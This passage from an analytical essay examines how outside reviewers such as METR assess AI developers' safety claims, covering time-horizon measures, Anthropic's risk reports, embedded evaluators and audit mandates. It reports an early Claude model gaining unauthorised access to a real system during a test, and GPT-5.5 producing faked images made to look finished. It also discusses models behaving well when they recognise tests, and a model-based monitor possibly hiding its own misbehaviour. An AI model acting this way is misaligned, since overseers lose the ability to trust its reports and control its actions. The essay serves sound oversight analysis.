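A score of 41.3 per cent supports the claim that AI can complete about two in five projects of this kind without help. It does not show that AI can do two-fifths of a freelancer's job, which also includes finding clients and working out what they want. The client also has to find out which projects succeeded. Canada's METEO was easy to rely on because it passed most of its failures to a translator, whereas GPT-5.5's faked images were designed to look finished.

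### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

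In early 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

The hours themselves are uncertain. In METR's January version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person at least eight hours, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she already thought this looked much too low.

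The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error increased with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people.

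The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two sets had many tasks in common. A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

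It is unclear how far the trend applies beyond programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated. Computers can check the answers in both fields, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts by rewarding the correct ones. METR's November tests also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

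In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam used horizons for 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

This is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. It does not mean that the models are 33 times less capable than their scores suggest, because an 80 per cent standard is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15 per cent of a company's tasks are impossible as described, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If more than 20 per cent are impossible, even a perfect model cannot reach 80 per cent,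 however short the tasks are.

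## Outside review of AI developers' claims

Outsiders can run benchmarks on a model that is sold to the public, but they cannot see how a model behaves when the developer's own staff use it, or how often the company's monitoring misses something. Developers rely on such evidence when they claim that a model is safe, so anyone who wants to check the claim needs their cooperation.

In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation set up a committee, ALPAC, to evaluate the field. No single committee does this for AI. The nearest equivalent is METR. It has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

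### What Anthropic claimed

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models as of July, chiefly Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

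Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that they were probably not badly misaligned, and that its safeguards would probably stop them if they were. The company thought it "very unlikely" that a model was severely misaligned across the board without its knowledge. If one was, it thought a catastrophe was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" by its safeguards.

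Anthropic based its "very unlikely" judgment on four weaker arguments, each of which it said made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They concerned its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models had received, and tests of their alignment. Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they do not share a flaw. If each argument cut the odds of misalignment to a third, four independent arguments would cut them to one eighty-first (3⁴ = 81), but four that depend on the same mistaken assumption might cut them no further than one would.

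If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models could be less reliable as evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested might be more common than it believed.

### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not change the conclusions.

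The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. These opinions are compatible, because the risk from a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low whatever its aims.

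The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Much of this monitoring consists of automated checks on records of what the models did, so a weakness there could let harmful behaviour continue unnoticed. Someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out. METR knew more, but it still depended on the examples that Anthropic chose for the internal report.

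Limited capability is a good reason to call a model safe, but it stops applying as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave it as one reason for agreeing that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. A year later it was the main reason, although the models had become much more capable.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grew by about 85 per cent between mid-July and the day METR published its review. A time horizon does not measure the ability to do harm unnoticed, which may grow faster or more slowly. Still, METR's agreement about the July models is only weak evidence about models released a year later.

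### More access and more secrecy

METR's access improved that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

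On 5 November METR published a review of another part of the same risk report, about AI that automates research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had far more to go on:

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Evidence from Anthropic | Internal version of the risk report | Private version of the report and extensive other data |
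| Was the risk low? | Yes, as a best guess | Yes |
| Main reservation | Report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The November reservation matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when they need more precautions. METR did not say that the models had definitely crossed this threshold.

The public could check less of METR's reasoning than before. The companion report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since the evidence concerned how a leading company speeds up its research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms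 what was missing.

However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check. Readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of trusting Anthropic, so METR's independence matters more.

### How independent METR is

In September Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was not independent and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the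 audit.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It would lose its access if the companies stopped cooperating, and it acknowledged that it depended on good relations with them. It had offered them a way to leave the exercise quietly, and had sometimes held back unflattering claims.

When a company quietly withdraws from an outside assessment, it distorts the public record, just as leaving failed attempts out of a robot film does, because readers see only the assessments that companies stayed for. Anthropic's right to veto the October review created the same risk. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it let a critical review appear, but if it had blocked another one, the public might never have known.

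Ending the veto answers part of Gyges's complaint, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR has repeatedly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so the ties have not made it uncritical. They could still affect how it words its criticisms or which ones it publishes.

### When the developer's evidence is wrong

An independent reviewer can still be misled by incomplete evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using published material, its own tests of the model and non-public evidence from Anthropic. Neither organisation knew then that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January.

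Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the incident occurred during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. It had overlooked another set, and found the January incident there only in August, while assembling material for METR.

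One incident in a faulty test might not have changed METR's opinion in March, but METR could not weigh evidence that Anthropic did not know it had. Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to the missing transcripts, so the prospect of review did some good before METR read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incidents as serious. Six evaluators would need about 3,200 working days, or more than 12 years, to review the flagged transcripts themselves, even if each read one a minute for eight hours a day.

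Random sampling, which worked well for Carroll's 144 sentences, would not help much either. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewers therefore need software to search for such incidents, and if that software is Claude, a misaligned model might overlook its own misbehaviour. They could reduce this risk by using another developer's model or by planting known incidents to see whether Claude finds them.

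Outside evidence can also support a conclusion that a company has argued for badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

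METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

### Audits from 2026 to 2028

METR's reviews have depended on companies volunteering. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams. This sets a deadline for a voluntary accord from September in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

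The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. ALPAC also lacked a standard to judge by until Carroll developed his method of rating translations. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules without such a method, but judging whether a model is aligned is much harder because nobody has a reliable test for it.

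Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described the state's new law as the first to do so. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, a judgement based on what models cannot do may be out of date well before the next audit.

### How this compares with ALPAC

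ALPAC had some advantages over METR, though not in every respect:

| | ALPAC | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The agencies that funded the research | METR is a non-profit; Anthropic supplies the embedded team's equipment and workspace |
| Reviewers' stakes | Some members worked in computational linguistics, which ALPAC wanted funded | Social ties to AI companies; dependence on their cooperation |
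| Access to raw results | Raw machine translations, which it printed | Internal report in October; extensive data in November, much of it secret |
| Experiments | Commissioned its own | Runs its own tests of models; the embedded team can also use internal tools |
| Need | Examined alongside quality and cost | Not examined |

ALPAC's sponsors were customers for machine translation, so they had reason to want to know if it failed. A company that hires an auditor, by contrast, wants a good result and can hire a different one next year. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a sensible rule, but reviewers also need access, which only the company can give.

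ALPAC printed the numbers behind its savings formula, so readers can still find its arithmetical mistakes and see how much the result depends on reading speed. EconoTimes quotes a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Readers cannot repeat METR's analysis of evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

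METR's reviews assess how large a risk is, but not whether the model is needed, which would mean considering whether its benefits justify the risk and whether a less capable model would do the job. ALPAC did consider alternatives, such as human translators, though it looked at too few kinds of customer. A rating of "low" is not enough to decide whether people outside the company should accept the risk, since they may bear the harm without sharing the profit.

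ALPAC expected the limits of existing systems to last longer than they did, as METEO later showed. Its pessimism discouraged research that might have succeeded sooner. A safety reviewer who similarly underestimates future AI may let a company put off safeguards until after it needs them. METR avoided this mistake in its autumn reviews by limiting its agreement to the models Anthropic had in July.
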